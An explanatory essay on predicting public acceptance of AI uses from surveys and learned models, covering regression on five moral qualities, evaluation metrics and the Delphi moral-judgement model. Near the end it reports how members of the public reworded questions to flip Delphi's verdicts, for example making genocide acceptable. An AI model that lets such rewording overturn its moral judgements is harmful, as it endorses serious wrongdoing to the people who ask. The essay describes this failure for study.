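# Predicting the ethical acceptability of AI systems with learned models

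## What is predicted, and how a predictor is built

An acceptability predictor is a learned model that takes a description of an AI system, a use of AI or an action and estimates how people would judge it morally. Developers and policymakers are interested in these predictors because they want to know before a release whether the public will approve. The methods come from survey research, moral psychology and machine learning.

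Suppose a company wants to sell an AI that interviews applicants for public benefits and determines whether they qualify, and wants to know whether people will accept it. Two research groups have asked survey participants in the United States about a similar use of AI. In *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people about an AI "Eligibility Interviewer" and four other AIs that would take over a human job. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) included "using AI to determine eligibility for government benefits and services" in a list of 100 items.

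### From a description to a score

The company first has to write down what its system does, including who makes the final decision. If the description leaves that out, readers have to guess, and the ratings then mix judgements about different systems. In Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, an earlier version of the same study, one participant would support the interviewer if it were "only used to read and screen applications but not for making decisions".

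To collect ratings, Mun and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a paid-survey website, and asked them two yes-or-no questions: whether someone should develop the technology, and whether they would ever use it. For the interviewer, 58 of the 100 said yes to development and 61 said yes to use. (These counts are converted from the study's averages of 0.16 and 0.22, where yes is 1 and no is −1.) Eriksson and colleagues used a seven-point scale from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable", with 4 as the neutral point. Each of their 589 participants rated 12 items, or about 70 ratings per item.

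The rating that person j gives to item i is y_ij, and the item mean, m_i, is the average of y_ij over the people who rated the item. The model receives x_i, which may be the text of the item's description or a set of measured features, and outputs a prediction, f(x_i). Building a predictor means finding an f whose predictions are close to m_i, including for items that nobody has rated yet.

Aggregation, which replaces many ratings with one value, can change the apparent verdict. The eligibility item in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues has a mean of 3.59, slightly on the unacceptable side, whereas 58% of the other panel favoured developing the interviewer. The questions, descriptions and samples differed, so the results need not match, but the same hundred people could produce both. If 58 people answer 5, 27 answer 2 and 15 answer 1, a majority finds the use acceptable and the mean is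 still 3.59. The company needs to decide in advance whether it cares about the mean or the percentage in favour.

Then someone fits a model. Eriksson and colleagues had participants tick which of five qualities applied to each item: that it is risky, creates benefit to someone, is dishonest, is unnatural, or reduces accountability. The share of people who tick a quality becomes that item's score on it, between 0 and 1. A linear regression then finds the weights that bring the weighted sum of the five scores as close as possible to the mean ratings. For the 40 organisational uses on the list, the formula came out as:

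f(x) = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

The eligibility item scored 0.49, 0.51, 0.21, 0.20 and 0.60 on these qualities, in the same order. From those scores, the formula gives 4.06, which is about half a point above the actual mean of 3.59 and on the other side of neutral. This test favors the formula, because the eligibility item was one of the 40 used to determine the weights.

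To score its own product with this kind of regression, the company would still have to survey people, asking five questions about the product's qualities instead of one about its acceptability. The answers would hint at why people object. Sixty per cent of participants thought that using AI for eligibility decisions reduces accountability. If a redesign, such as having a named caseworker sign each decision, cut that share to 20 per cent, the formula would add 0.4 points to the predicted rating. This is a guess, because the weights describe differences between forty uses, and changing a single use may not move its rating by the same amount.

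### Measuring how good the predictions are

Five invented uses of AI in a benefits office can illustrate the usual measures. Suppose the model has one feature, the share of people who call the use risky, and fits a straight line to the mean ratings. The best line for all five uses is f(x) = 6.2 − 4.4 × risk.

| Invented use | Risk score | Mean rating | Prediction, line fitted to all five | Prediction, line fitted to the other four |
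|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminds applicants of missing documents | 0.1 | 6 | 5.76 | 5.50 |
| Translates the application form | 0.2 | 5 | 5.32 | 5.52 |
| Interviews applicants | 0.5 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Flags applications for fraud checks | 0.8 | 3 | 2.68 | 2.48 |
| Rejects applications with no human review | 0.9 | 2 | 2.24 | 2.50 |

*Mean absolute error* is the average size of the miss, in points on the rating scale. For the line fitted to all five items, the misses are 0.24, 0.32, 0, 0.32 and 0.24, which average 0.22.

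*Variance explained*, or R², compares the model with a lazy rival that predicts the overall average for every item. The formula is

R² = 1 − (sum of (m_i − f(x_i))²) / (sum of (m_i − M)²)

where M is the average of all the item means, here 4. The lazy rival's squared misses are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which sum to 10. The line's squared misses sum to 0.32. So R² is 1 − 0.032, or about 0.97, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would be no better than the rival.

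Both figures are calculated on the same items used to fit the line. A held-out test instead checks a model on items that its builders kept out of the fitting. *Leave-one-out testing* is the version for small collections. For each item in turn, it fits the model to all the other items and predicts the one left out. The last column of the table shows the result. For example, without the document reminder, the best line through the other four items is 5.9 − 4 × risk, which gives 5.50 for the reminder, while people gave it a 6. Across the five items, the mean absolute error rises to 0.41 and R² falls to 0.90. The drop tends to be larger when a model has many weights and is fitted to few items.

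R² depends on how much the items differ from one another, so a high value is easier to get with a list that runs from the harmless to the outrageous. Scoring the same leave-one-out predictions on only the three middle items lowers R² from 0.90 to 0.73. A developer choosing between similar designs should therefore look at the absolute error first. An error of half a point is small relative to the whole scale, but it may be larger than the difference between two versions of a benefits interviewer.

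For yes-or-no judgements, the common measure is *accuracy against a majority label*. If ten people judge each of the five uses, and 10, 8, 6, 3 and 1 of them say "acceptable", the majority labels are yes, yes, yes, no, no. A model that outputs yes, yes, no, no, no matches four of the five labels, so its accuracy is 80%. Because people disagreed with each other, even a model with perfect accuracy would contradict 10 of the 50 individual answers. The label is also unreliable when opinion is nearly even. If 58 of 100 people say yes to the eligibility interviewer, the sampling error is about ten percentage points in either direction, so a second panel could plausibly have a majority against it.

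### Three kinds of model

A regression on rated qualities, the kind of predictor already shown, has a handful of weights that anyone can read, and a hundred items can be enough to fit it. But its only information about an item is the scores people supply, and researchers have to pick the right qualities beforehand. Eriksson and colleagues started with 12 candidate qualities in a pilot survey of 120 people and kept the five that predicted best.

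A text model trained on labelled examples takes the description itself as x_i. Its builders usually start with a model that has already learned the general patterns of language from a large body of text. They then feed it many descriptions, each labelled with a human judgement such as "wrong" or "acceptable", and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the gap between output and label. The trained model can score a new description in a fraction of a second, without a panel. However, this method requires a much larger collection of labels, and the model's scores reflect the origin and faults of those labels. The learned function also can't be read as a formula. Because wording is the only input, rewording a description can change its score even if the facts stay the same.

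The easiest option is to give the description to a general language model, such as one behind a popular chatbot, and ask for a judgement without any further training. The question "Is this acceptable?" elicits whatever verdict the model's training has made likely, while "What average rating would American adults give this, from 1 to 7?" elicits a forecast of a survey result. Only the forecast has an obvious m_i to compare it with. Testing is also difficult, because leave-one-out testing relies on the tester controlling what goes into the fit, and with a general language model the tester usually doesn't. Eriksson and colleagues published their data openly, so the training text of a later model may include the figure of 3.59, and an accurate answer from that model could be recall rather than prediction.

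### Acceptance and ethical acceptability

All of these models estimate what people approve of, not whether a technology is morally justified. Philosophers of technology call the first social acceptance and the second ethical acceptability. *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (Taebi, 2016) defines social acceptance as the fact that a community accepts a new technology, "or merely tolerates" it, and ethical acceptability as a reflection on the technology that takes into account "the moral issues that emerge from its introduction". Surveys or people's behaviour can establish social acceptance, which is descriptive, but ethical acceptability is normative and requires an argument about what is right. People may accept something that is ethically unjustifiable, as *Telemedicine in nursing homes* points out, or reject something that is justifiable.

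One of Taebi's examples is a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana. A company asked local communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and they did, without ever being told exactly what kind of plant it was. The process also drew on the views of communities farther away rather than those closest to the proposed sites. The plant gained acceptance of a sort, but from people who were badly informed and were the wrong people to ask.

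Both faults have milder cousins in the benefits case. Raters see a short description, and they are mostly not the ones who would sit the interview. Among the 100 people who judged the eligibility interviewer for Mun and colleagues, seven were unemployed and looking for work, and five were unable to work because of a disability. (Others may have claimed benefits too; the published demographics don't show it.)

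Ethical analysis should still take the surveys into account. Taebi also faults ethical analyses that leave out the people affected, who have a right to be informed about risks and to consent to them, and who often know things about their own situation that an analyst doesn't. Unpopularity can point to a real moral fault. *How to Weigh Values in Value Sensitive Design* (Van de Kaa, Rezaei, Taebi, van de Poel and colleagues, 2019) cites the rollout of smart electricity meters in the Netherlands, which neglected privacy and was delayed for several years by public opposition. Philosophers dispute how much approval counts as evidence of acceptability.

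The vocabulary can also mislead. *Making sense of acceptance and acceptability* (Moesker, Pesch and Doorn, 2024) compares how different fields use the two words in research on energy technology. In innovation studies, "acceptability" often means a person's willingness to adopt a product, and "acceptance" means actual use. Ethicists of technology mostly keep "acceptability" for a moral evaluation. Eriksson and colleagues asked participants how "acceptable or unacceptable" they found each item, so the answers are acceptability ratings in name, but they measure acceptance.

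### Three targets

People also confuse three kinds of judgement that a model might predict. The first is about a use of AI, such as whether a benefits agency should let an AI decide who qualifies. The second is about an AI system's own conduct, such as whether it was wrong for the AI interviewer to promise an applicant confidentiality and then pass her answers on. The third is about everyday human actions, such as a caseworker breaking the same promise. Each can be written as a one-line description with a rating attached. A text model will accept any of these descriptions as input, and its score looks the same whichever kind its builders trained it on.

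A model that succeeds on one target may well fail on another. Teaching young children is morally unobjectionable work for a person, but only 38 of the 100 participants in the study by Mun and colleagues wanted anyone to develop an AI elementary school teacher. Some of the objectors wrote that an AI would lack empathy, or that children need a human touch. They objected to having an AI do the task rather than to the task itself. A model trained only on judgements of human conduct may have learned very little that helps it predict such objections.

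Even a single survey can mix targets. Of the 100 items that Eriksson and colleagues used, 80 describe uses of AI. The other 20 describe how people treat an AI, such as thanking an assistant or deleting an AI companion that asks not to be "killed". Many studies of moral prediction test their models only on what people do to one another. The company with the benefits interviewer should check which items a study used before trusting its R².

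## Forecasting public approval from a few moral qualities

Eriksson and colleagues think the public's moral reaction to a new use of AI is largely predictable. They argue that people judge an endless variety of situations by a handful of moral considerations. If those considerations stay the same across uses of AI, a researcher who knows how risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or unaccountable a use seems to people can roughly predict how acceptable they will find it. Before the main survey, the team registered a forecast that these five qualities would explain at least half of the variance in acceptability ratings.

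### A hundred items and five tick-boxes

The list of items began with 113 suggestions from researchers at Mälardalen University and the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden. The team merged duplicates and used the remaining 88 in the pilot survey that narrowed 12 candidate qualities to five. They then dropped items in which the moral problem had little to do with AI, such as academic dishonesty in general. They kept 67 and wrote 33 new ones to fill gaps. The final list has 40 personal uses of AI, 40 organisational uses and 20 ways of treating an AI.

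Each of the 589 Americans in the main survey saw 12 items, either all personal or all organisational, and went through them three times. They first reported their experience of each item, then ticked the qualities that applied to it, and finally rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. The mean ratings range from 1.31, for letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear bombs, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant. Sixty-one of the 100 items have mean ratings below the neutral point of 4.

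In leave-one-out testing, the five qualities explained 91.4% of the variance in these means. Since the means have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 0.35 points. A forecast this accurate easily separates robot surgery with no doctor present, which people rated 1.90, from AI staff scheduling, which they rated 5.70. It is less helpful when the company wants to know whether the public will rate a middling use above or below neutral, because 22 of the 100 items lie within 0.35 points of neutral. It also predicts only the average of about 70 raters, who often disagreed with one another.

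With only risk and benefit in the regression, the variance explained drops to 69.6%, and the typical error grows to about 0.65 points. Risk and benefit alone don't explain why participants rated relying on AI to manage personal finances as more acceptable (4.25) than using it to make a dating profile more attractive or successful (3.23). Most participants (79%) thought the financial use was risky, compared with 19% for the dating profile, and the benefit scores were close, at 0.44 and 0.48. The dishonesty scores account for much of the difference in acceptability, since 84% called the dating profile dishonest, against 1% for the financial manager.

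Eriksson and colleagues also fitted a separate regression to each of the three groups of items:

| Group of items | Starting value | Risk | Benefit | Dishonesty | Unnaturalness | Reduced accountability | R², with no items held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal uses (40) | 3.90 | −1.04 | +2.72 | −1.16 | −1.59 | −0.11 | 0.944 |
| Organisational uses (40) | 5.92 | −1.64 | +1.05 | −2.27 | −2.62 | −0.99 | 0.969 |
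| Treatment of AI (20) | 6.44 | −2.01 | +0.26 | −2.73 | −2.74 | −0.81 | 0.873 |

A weight is the difference in points between an item for which nobody ticks the quality and one for which everybody does, if the other scores are equal. For personal uses, approval is 1.36 points higher when 80% of people see a benefit than when 30% do. For organisational uses, the same comparison gives a difference of about half a point, and the weight is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Reduced accountability has a clear effect only for organisational uses. Eriksson and colleagues find this pattern theoretically meaningful, and someone choosing a tool for themselves would understandably care most about what it does for them.

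The individual weights are less reliable than the predictions. The qualities overlap (uses that seem unnatural seldom seem beneficial, with a correlation of −0.62 across the 100 items), so quite different sets of weights can produce similar predictions. For example, people rated AI customer service with no human involvement, an organisational item, 5.12. The organisational formula predicts 4.86, and the personal formula, which has very different weights, predicts 4.93. For criminal sentencing without human review, which people rated 1.85, the two formulas predict 1.83 and 2.18. A developer can trust the predicted rating more than the claim that any one quality matters more in one setting than in another.

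### Three predictions by hand

The formula for the treatment of AI, the last row of the table, is:

f(x) = 6.44 − 2.01 × risk + 0.26 × benefit − 2.73 × dishonesty − 2.74 × unnaturalness − 0.81 × reduced accountability

Eriksson and colleagues published the quality scores of all 20 items, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Here it is for three of them:

| Treatment of an AI | Risk | Benefit | Dishonesty | Unnatural-ness | Reduced accountability | Formula | Actual mean |
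|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanking an assistant and treating it with courtesy | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 6.04 | 6.01 |
| A company giving an AI false training data to bias its results | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 1.56 | 1.50 |
| An organisation shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 4.26 | 5.24 |

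Predicted approval for thanking an assistant starts at 6.44, rises by 0.16 for its benefit, and falls by 0.52 because 19% of people find it unnatural. The other qualities subtract another 0.04. For the false training data, dishonesty subtracts 2.59 points and risk subtracts another 1.15.

These are fitted values, since all three items were among the 20 that determined the regression's weights. A regression with six adjustable numbers can fit 20 data points fairly closely, so the two near-perfect predictions are weaker evidence than they look. The large error on the third item is more interesting because the correct value was in the data used to fit the regression.

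For the shutdown, the formula comes out almost a full point too low. It puts the act just above neutral, while people found it clearly acceptable. The formula errs about as badly in the other direction for being consistently rude to a voice assistant, giving 3.86 where people answered 2.82. Over all 20 items the mean absolute error is 0.32, and these two items contribute more than half of the squared error. Sampling error in the ratings is an unlikely explanation for the shutdown. With about 70 raters and a mean of 5.24 on a seven-point scale, the standard error can't be larger than about a third of a point, however much people disagreed. (The quality scores have sampling error too, which adds a little.)

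A more plausible explanation is that people also judge these acts by something outside the five qualities. The tick-boxes don't cover cruelty or disrespect, which is presumably what is wrong with insulting an assistant all day. They also don't cover whether the person is entitled to do the act. In the preprint, Eriksson and colleagues called it a paradox that people extend courtesy to AI systems yet accept switching off one that asks to continue. In the journal version, published in 2026, they argue that the attitudes are consistent because people are judging human actions, rejecting deception and coercion as bad ways to act but accepting termination "as a legitimate exercise of control".

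That may well be right, but legitimate control isn't one of the five qualities, so the regression couldn't account for it. If it raises approval, the formula should also underestimate approval for the other termination on the list, deleting an AI companion that asks not to be "killed". It does, predicting 4.20 against an actual 4.75. Two items are weak evidence for a sixth quality, but they show how the method can fail. When a product raises a consideration that the five qualities leave out, the formula still returns a number, with no sign that anything is missing.

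### Risk, benefit and refusal on principle

Other researchers have used fewer qualities. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,100 people who matched the German population in age, gender and education. Each participant rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI will do in ten years, such as "carries out medical diagnoses" or "is misused by criminals". They used six-point scales to rate how likely, how risky and how useful each development was, and whether it was positive or negative overall. The researchers call this last rating the value of the development.

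With the averages converted to a scale from −100 to +100, risk and benefit explained 96.5% of the variance in value, with weights of −0.49 for risk and +0.67 for benefit. The perceived likelihood of a development had no significant relationship to its value. For medical diagnosis, with a risk of +20.9 and a benefit of +32.3, the German formula gives a value of about +14, compared with an actual value of +16.

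Two qualities do well in Germany, while the American study needed five. Eriksson and colleagues point to a difference in what people rated. The German statements mostly describe capabilities and outcomes, while the American items describe decisions that people make about AI. In a statement such as "AI improves our health", nobody is deceiving anyone or dodging responsibility, so the other three qualities can explain little.

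The questions probably contribute too. Asking whether something is useful is nearly the same as asking whether it is positive, and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.90 across the 71 topics. Moral acceptability is less similar to usefulness. The German list also ranges from better health to the destruction of humanity, and that range by itself raises R². Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of topics may have biased the results and that quick ratings on single scales capture people's rules of thumb more than careful assessment. The 96.5% was also calculated on the same topics used to fit the model, although with 71 topics and so few weights, holding some out would probably change it little.

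Risk and benefit need separate questions. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of public attitudes to chatbots, 77% of respondents agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits and 70% that they felt worried about the potential risks, so many people must have agreed with both. A single scale from worried to enthusiastic would put them in the middle, along with people who have no strong feelings.

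A survey about jobs suggests that some objections to AI have nothing to do with risk and benefit. In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations from Americans. Given what AI can do now, participants supported automating 30% of the occupations. When the researchers described an AI that outperforms humans at lower cost, support rose to 58%, as a risk-and-benefit model would predict. But for 12% of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, better performance did not persuade participants, because they found automating these jobs morally repugnant. On a repugnance scale from 1 to 7, automating the work of clergy scored 5.91 and that of file clerks 2.17.

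For most products, risk and benefit may predict public approval fairly well, but the predictions will be least accurate for the minority of uses that people reject on principle. Developers most need warning about these uses, because making the AI more capable won't make people approve of them.

### Does approval grow with experience?

A forecast made before release also has to allow for people getting used to the product. Eriksson and colleagues compared each participant's average rating of 12 items with the average across all participants for the same items. People with more experience of AI in general tended to be more approving, but the correlation was modest (0.22), accounting for about 5% of the differences between people.

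Experience of a particular use predicted approval of it somewhat better. The median correlation was 0.34 for personal uses, 0.21 for organisational uses and 0.22 for ways of treating an AI. The correlations were much stronger across items than across people, between 0.68 and 0.73 in the three groups. The uses that participants reported most experience of, such as AI help with office work, also tended to be the most acceptable.

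Eriksson and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which acceptable uses spread, people gain experience of them, and approval rises further. If so, a survey taken before release will underestimate approval of a product that people go on to use, while an initially unpopular product may never become familiar. But their data fit equally well with the reverse explanation, that people who already approve of AI are more likely to try it.

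The organisational items provide some evidence here. Customers don't choose whether their bank answers the phone with an AI, but the correlation is still positive for such uses. It is weaker than for personal uses, as one would expect if choice explains part of the link. The measure of experience also makes the link harder to interpret, because one of its two questions asked how common the use is in the participant's country, and people may find common things more acceptable. Only a study that follows the same people over time could separate these explanations.

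The five qualities account for part of the association. People with experience of a use tend to see more benefit in it and less risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an association passes through an intermediate variable, put the share at 43.9% on average. A predictor that uses only the quality scores would miss the rest.

Familiarity may not always reassure people, either. According to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a report on opinion research, people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can also be more concerned about certain risks or uses. Understanding AI is different from having experience with it, but a company shouldn't count on objections fading as people learn what its product does.

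### Do the qualities come before the verdict?

The most serious objection to the 91.4% is that the same people judged both the moral qualities and the acceptability of each use of AI. Someone who dislikes a use may tick "risky" and "dishonest" to express that dislike. In that case, their opinion of the use determines the quality scores, and a high R² mostly shows that people answer consistently. Putting the tick-boxes before the acceptability question doesn't prevent this, since people can dislike an idea as soon as they read it.

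Splitting the sample wouldn't solve the problem. If one panel ticked the boxes and another rated acceptability, an unpopular use would still get more ticks for bad qualities, because the first panel would dislike it too.

Eriksson and colleagues tried a stricter check that deals with this more directly. For each item, they calculated the quality scores separately for participants who found it acceptable and those who found it unacceptable, then averaged the two groups with equal weight. In a hypothetical case, 60% of objectors and 20% of supporters tick "dishonest" on every item. An item with 80% objectors then gets a dishonesty score of 0.52, and an item with 20% objectors gets 0.28. These scores differ only because the share of objectors differs, which makes dishonesty appear to predict approval. Averaging the groups equally removes this false signal by giving both items a score of 0.40.

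With scores calculated this way, the five qualities explained 46.6% of the variance, slightly below the 50% threshold Eriksson and colleagues had set for their main test. They describe the predictive power as still high, but with a typical error of almost 0.9 points, the predictions would be of little use to a company comparing two designs.

This check is harsh, however, because one camp is tiny for the most extreme items. The nuclear item's average of 1.31 means that at most about five of its roughly 70 raters found it acceptable, yet those few people's ticks make up half of the item's score. This noise lowers R² even if the theory is correct. The true contribution of the qualities probably lies between the two figures, but the published analyses don't allow a more exact answer.

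Supporters and objectors agreed fairly well about which uses are risky, with a correlation of 0.69 between their scores. The correlation was 0.66 for reduced accountability, 0.59 for dishonesty and 0.55 for unnaturalness, but only 0.20 for benefit. Benefit has the largest weight in the formula for personal uses, so that formula depends heavily on the quality the two groups agree about least.

If the company only wants a forecast, it matters little that a quality score partly reflects approval, because the score still rises and falls with approval. It is a problem if the company wants to use the score to redesign the system. If people call a benefits interviewer dishonest because they already dislike it, adding a clear notice that applicants are talking to an AI may change very little.

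### Predicting before release

Leave-one-out testing withholds an item's acceptability rating from the regression but still uses its quality scores, which the same participants supplied earlier in the same survey. The 91.4% therefore measures how well approval of a use can be calculated when researchers already know how people rate it on five other qualities. Researchers don't have those ratings for a product that nobody has surveyed.

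The company with the benefits interviewer would need a panel to get the five scores, but it could ask that panel directly how acceptable the interviewer is, which would avoid prediction error. Its staff could guess the scores while the product is only an idea, though they may not see the risks that the public sees.

The main survey also did not test the choice of the five qualities on entirely new items, because 67 of its items came from the pilot, which had already been used to help choose those qualities. The effect is probably small, since different people answered the two surveys and the five qualities were chosen from only 12. The data are public, so anyone could settle the question by calculating a separate result for the 33 new items.

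These forecasts also go out of date. The American weights come from a single survey, and Eriksson and colleagues warn that new moral concerns may emerge as AI improves. In Friis and Riley's survey, the jump from 30% to 58% came entirely from describing the AI as more capable and cheaper. People who rate a product today are presumably imagining today's technology, but the company may release something better.

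A language model could in principle replace the panel. It would read the description, estimate what share of people would tick each box, and pass the five estimates to the regression. The regression would then predict approval from the text alone, and a reader could still see which quality had lowered the score. No published study seems to have tried this combination.

The closest existing work predicts only perceived risk. *Predicting Risk Perception* represents each source of risk by the pattern of words that occur around it in large collections of text. A standard machine-learning model learns to map these patterns to participants' risk ratings and can then estimate ratings for risks outside its training data without a new survey. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that language-model embeddings, the lists of numbers these models use to represent text, also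 account for a substantial part of the variance in how risky people find things. It is not yet known whether the same approach would work for unnaturalness or reduced accountability.

A recent test of simulated survey answers gives some reason for caution. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, gave four language models the profiles of real respondents to a 2024 European Union survey and had the models answer its questions about AI. None of the four was among the strongest models available by late 2026. Several reproduced much of the ranking of age and education groups on broad attitudes to AI. But a model could rank the groups correctly and still be far off on the level of their answers, and the models had particular difficulty reproducing attitudes to specific workplace uses of AI.

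The five-quality regression predicts a rating from a weighted sum of the scores, so their levels matter as much as their order. If a language model scored the dishonesty of an organisational use at 0.4 when the public's score was 0.2, the predicted rating would fall by 0.45 points, which is more than the formula's typical error with scores from real people.

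## Teaching a model moral judgement from labelled examples: Delphi

Unlike a regression on rated qualities, a text model trained on labelled examples doesn't need a panel for each new product. The best-known one for moral judgement is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) put online in October 2021. Delphi predicts how people in the United States judge everyday human conduct, such as skipping work or lying to a friend. AI2 did not design it to judge uses of AI, so its results are only indirect evidence about the benefits interviewer.

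### Why examples rather than rules

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (preprint 2021, journal version 2025), give two reasons for learning moral judgement from examples. The first is that moral rules can conflict. "It is wrong to lie" and "it is wrong to hurt your loved ones" both sound right, but someone who lies to protect a loved one's feelings breaks the first rule to keep the second. A programmer who writes down both rules needs a third to settle the conflict, and soon needs exceptions to the third. The second is that early AI researchers tried to write intelligence as logical rules, but their programs could not handle the variety of real inputs, while later systems succeeded by learning patterns from large numbers of examples.

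The other reason is that whoever writes the rules decides which principles count. If the model learns from many people's verdicts on simple, familiar cases, the researchers' own moral views have less influence on the result. Those views still have some influence, as Jiang and colleagues concede, because researchers choose the cases and the people to ask.

In 1951 the philosopher John Rawls proposed a "decision procedure for ethics", which would collect people's judgements of many moral cases and look for principles that account for them. Nobody could do this on a large scale at the time, but Jiang and colleagues argue that paid online workers can now supply the judgements and a neural network can find the patterns.

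Rawls's 1951 paper, however, counts only the considered judgements of people who are informed, reasonable and alert to their own prejudices, whereas Delphi's labels come mostly from educated, white American crowdworkers. Delphi also doesn't produce the principles Rawls wanted, because any patterns it finds are stored in billions of weights that nobody can read as a moral theory.

Rawls came to think that collecting judgements was not enough, since a prejudice that most people share would show up in the pattern just like a sound moral conviction. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he argued that ethics has to "work from both ends", using common judgements and principles of justice to correct each other. The philosopher revises both until they fit together, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues accept this and present Delphi as the first half of the process, in which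 a model learns from common judgements.

### How Delphi works

Delphi is based on T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Researchers at AI2 had already trained T5 on several collections of common-sense questions, producing a model called UNICORN. Jiang and colleagues started from UNICORN because moral judgements often depend on ordinary facts. For example, a model needs some knowledge of electricity to judge why nobody should ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin.

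The final stage of training, on moral judgements, used the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million labelled examples that the team assembled from existing datasets. About 21,000 clear-cut everyday cases came from ETHICS, a forerunner of Delphi. *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) introduced ETHICS to test whether language models can predict moral judgements.

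The examples come in two forms:

- In yes/no mode, the input is a claim such as "women cannot be scientists", and the model has to agree or disagree and add a short reply ("no, women can"). There are about 478,000 of these.
- In free-form mode, the input describes a situation, and the model has to classify it as positive, negative or discretionary (up to the individual) and then put the verdict into words. There are about 1.2 million of these.

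The worded verdict is more detailed than the class. For example, the verdict on driving a friend to the airport in the morning is "considerate", and the verdict on doing it without bringing your licence is "irresponsible".

The 1.7 million examples come from a smaller number of separate human judgements, because the team generated some examples from others. A program reversed rules such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to produce statements the model had to reject, such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". The team rephrased situations as questions and varied the punctuation and capitals so that Delphi would cope with untidy typing. They also placed the same action in different contexts.

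That last step matters for verdicts like these, which Jiang and colleagues give as examples:

| Situation | Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|
| Killing a bear | It's wrong |
| Killing a bear to save a child | It's okay |
| Killing a bear to please a child | It's wrong |
| Throwing a ball | It's okay |
| Throwing a metal ball | It's dangerous |
| Throwing a meat ball | It's rude |

The second and third situations differ by one verb. A model that approved of anything done for a child would get the third wrong, and one that condemned all killing would get the second wrong. The examples with balls show that context can also change the kind of objection, from danger to bad manners.

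### What the tests found

Delphi was right on 92.8% of held-out items from the Norm Bank, all of which concern human conduct. The general language models in the comparison scored between 60.2% (GPT-3) and 79.5% (GPT-4).

The paper describes that test in two ways, which differ in strictness. The opening pages describe the 92.8% as agreement with the crowdworkers' labels. The caption to the results chart attributes it to human evaluation of 1,000 test items, and the methods section explains that three crowdworkers judged whether each of the model's answers was plausible, with the majority deciding. The second standard is looser, because people can find an answer plausible even if they would not have given it themselves. Many people would accept either "it's rude" or "it's okay" as a judgement of ignoring a friend's phone call.

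The comparison with GPT-4 is out of date, because developers have released several generations of stronger models since GPT-4 came out in 2023, and Jiang and colleagues tested none of them. The comparison was uneven even at the time, because Delphi had trained on the Norm Bank's way of labelling, while GPT-4 scored 79.5% without seeing any examples. When the researchers put up to 30 labelled examples into GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy rose from 60.2% to 82.8%. So few examples can't have taught GPT-3 much about morality. They probably showed it what sort of answer the test required, and the same help might have improved GPT-4's score. Delphi's lead over general models is therefore weak evidence that a model needs a dedicated moral training set.

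The experiment on the amount of training data may be more useful to someone building a predictor today. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than 2,000, and 93.2% with all of them. A thousand times more data roughly halved the errors, which suggests that the model had most of the relevant knowledge before the moral training began. A research group could afford to collect 2,000 labelled descriptions of AI uses, but these might not be enough for similar accuracy, because the text that T5 and UNICORN learned from presumably contains much more about manners and friendship than about automated benefits decisions.

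The variety of the examples mattered as well as their number. A model trained only on simple actions ("speaking") scored 87.1%. Another, trained on a set a seventh of the size that mixed simple actions with elaborate ones ("speaking loudly in a library"), scored 89.7%. Yejin Choi, who led the project, said in GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* that her team didn't know exactly why complex cases help so much.

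Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 new situations that add context to a basic act, as the bear examples do. On these, Delphi's accuracy was 16.1% higher than GPT-3's. When the added context made people judge an act better or worse, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction. Agreement fell to 74.5% when the size of the shift was counted too. This is good evidence that Delphi does more than react to single words, although the people who built the model also wrote the test.

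### Three million questions from the public

The public demonstration, Ask Delphi, went online on 14 October 2021 and let anyone type in a situation and read the model's verdict. AI2 (2021) reported millions of inputs in the first few weeks, and GeekWire put the number at 3 million. That version was 92.1% accurate in the laboratory, but only a little over 80% accurate on the public's inputs.

Some of Delphi's wrong answers were appalling. According to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi* (2021), it approved of a white supremacist slogan and rated being straight as "more morally acceptable" than being gay. Visitors also learned to change its answers by rewording their questions. Delphi rated drunk driving as wrong, but "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one" as fine. Adding "if it makes everyone happy" changed its rating of genocide to acceptable, and adding "without apologizing"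 changed its rating of making pancakes to rude. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, two philosophers writing for the Carnegie Council, found that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as "okay" but spending $15 billion as "wasteful".

Delphi's verdict on genocide probably has the same source as its correct verdict on the bear. Delphi had learned from its labelled examples that a good purpose makes an act more acceptable. It also needed examples of acts so terrible that no purpose excuses them, and Jiang and colleagues report that the Norm Bank had too few of these. People seldom ask one another whether a good purpose would justify mass murder. A held-out test drawn from the Norm Bank has the same gap, which helps explain how Delphi could score above 90% and still fail so badly in public.

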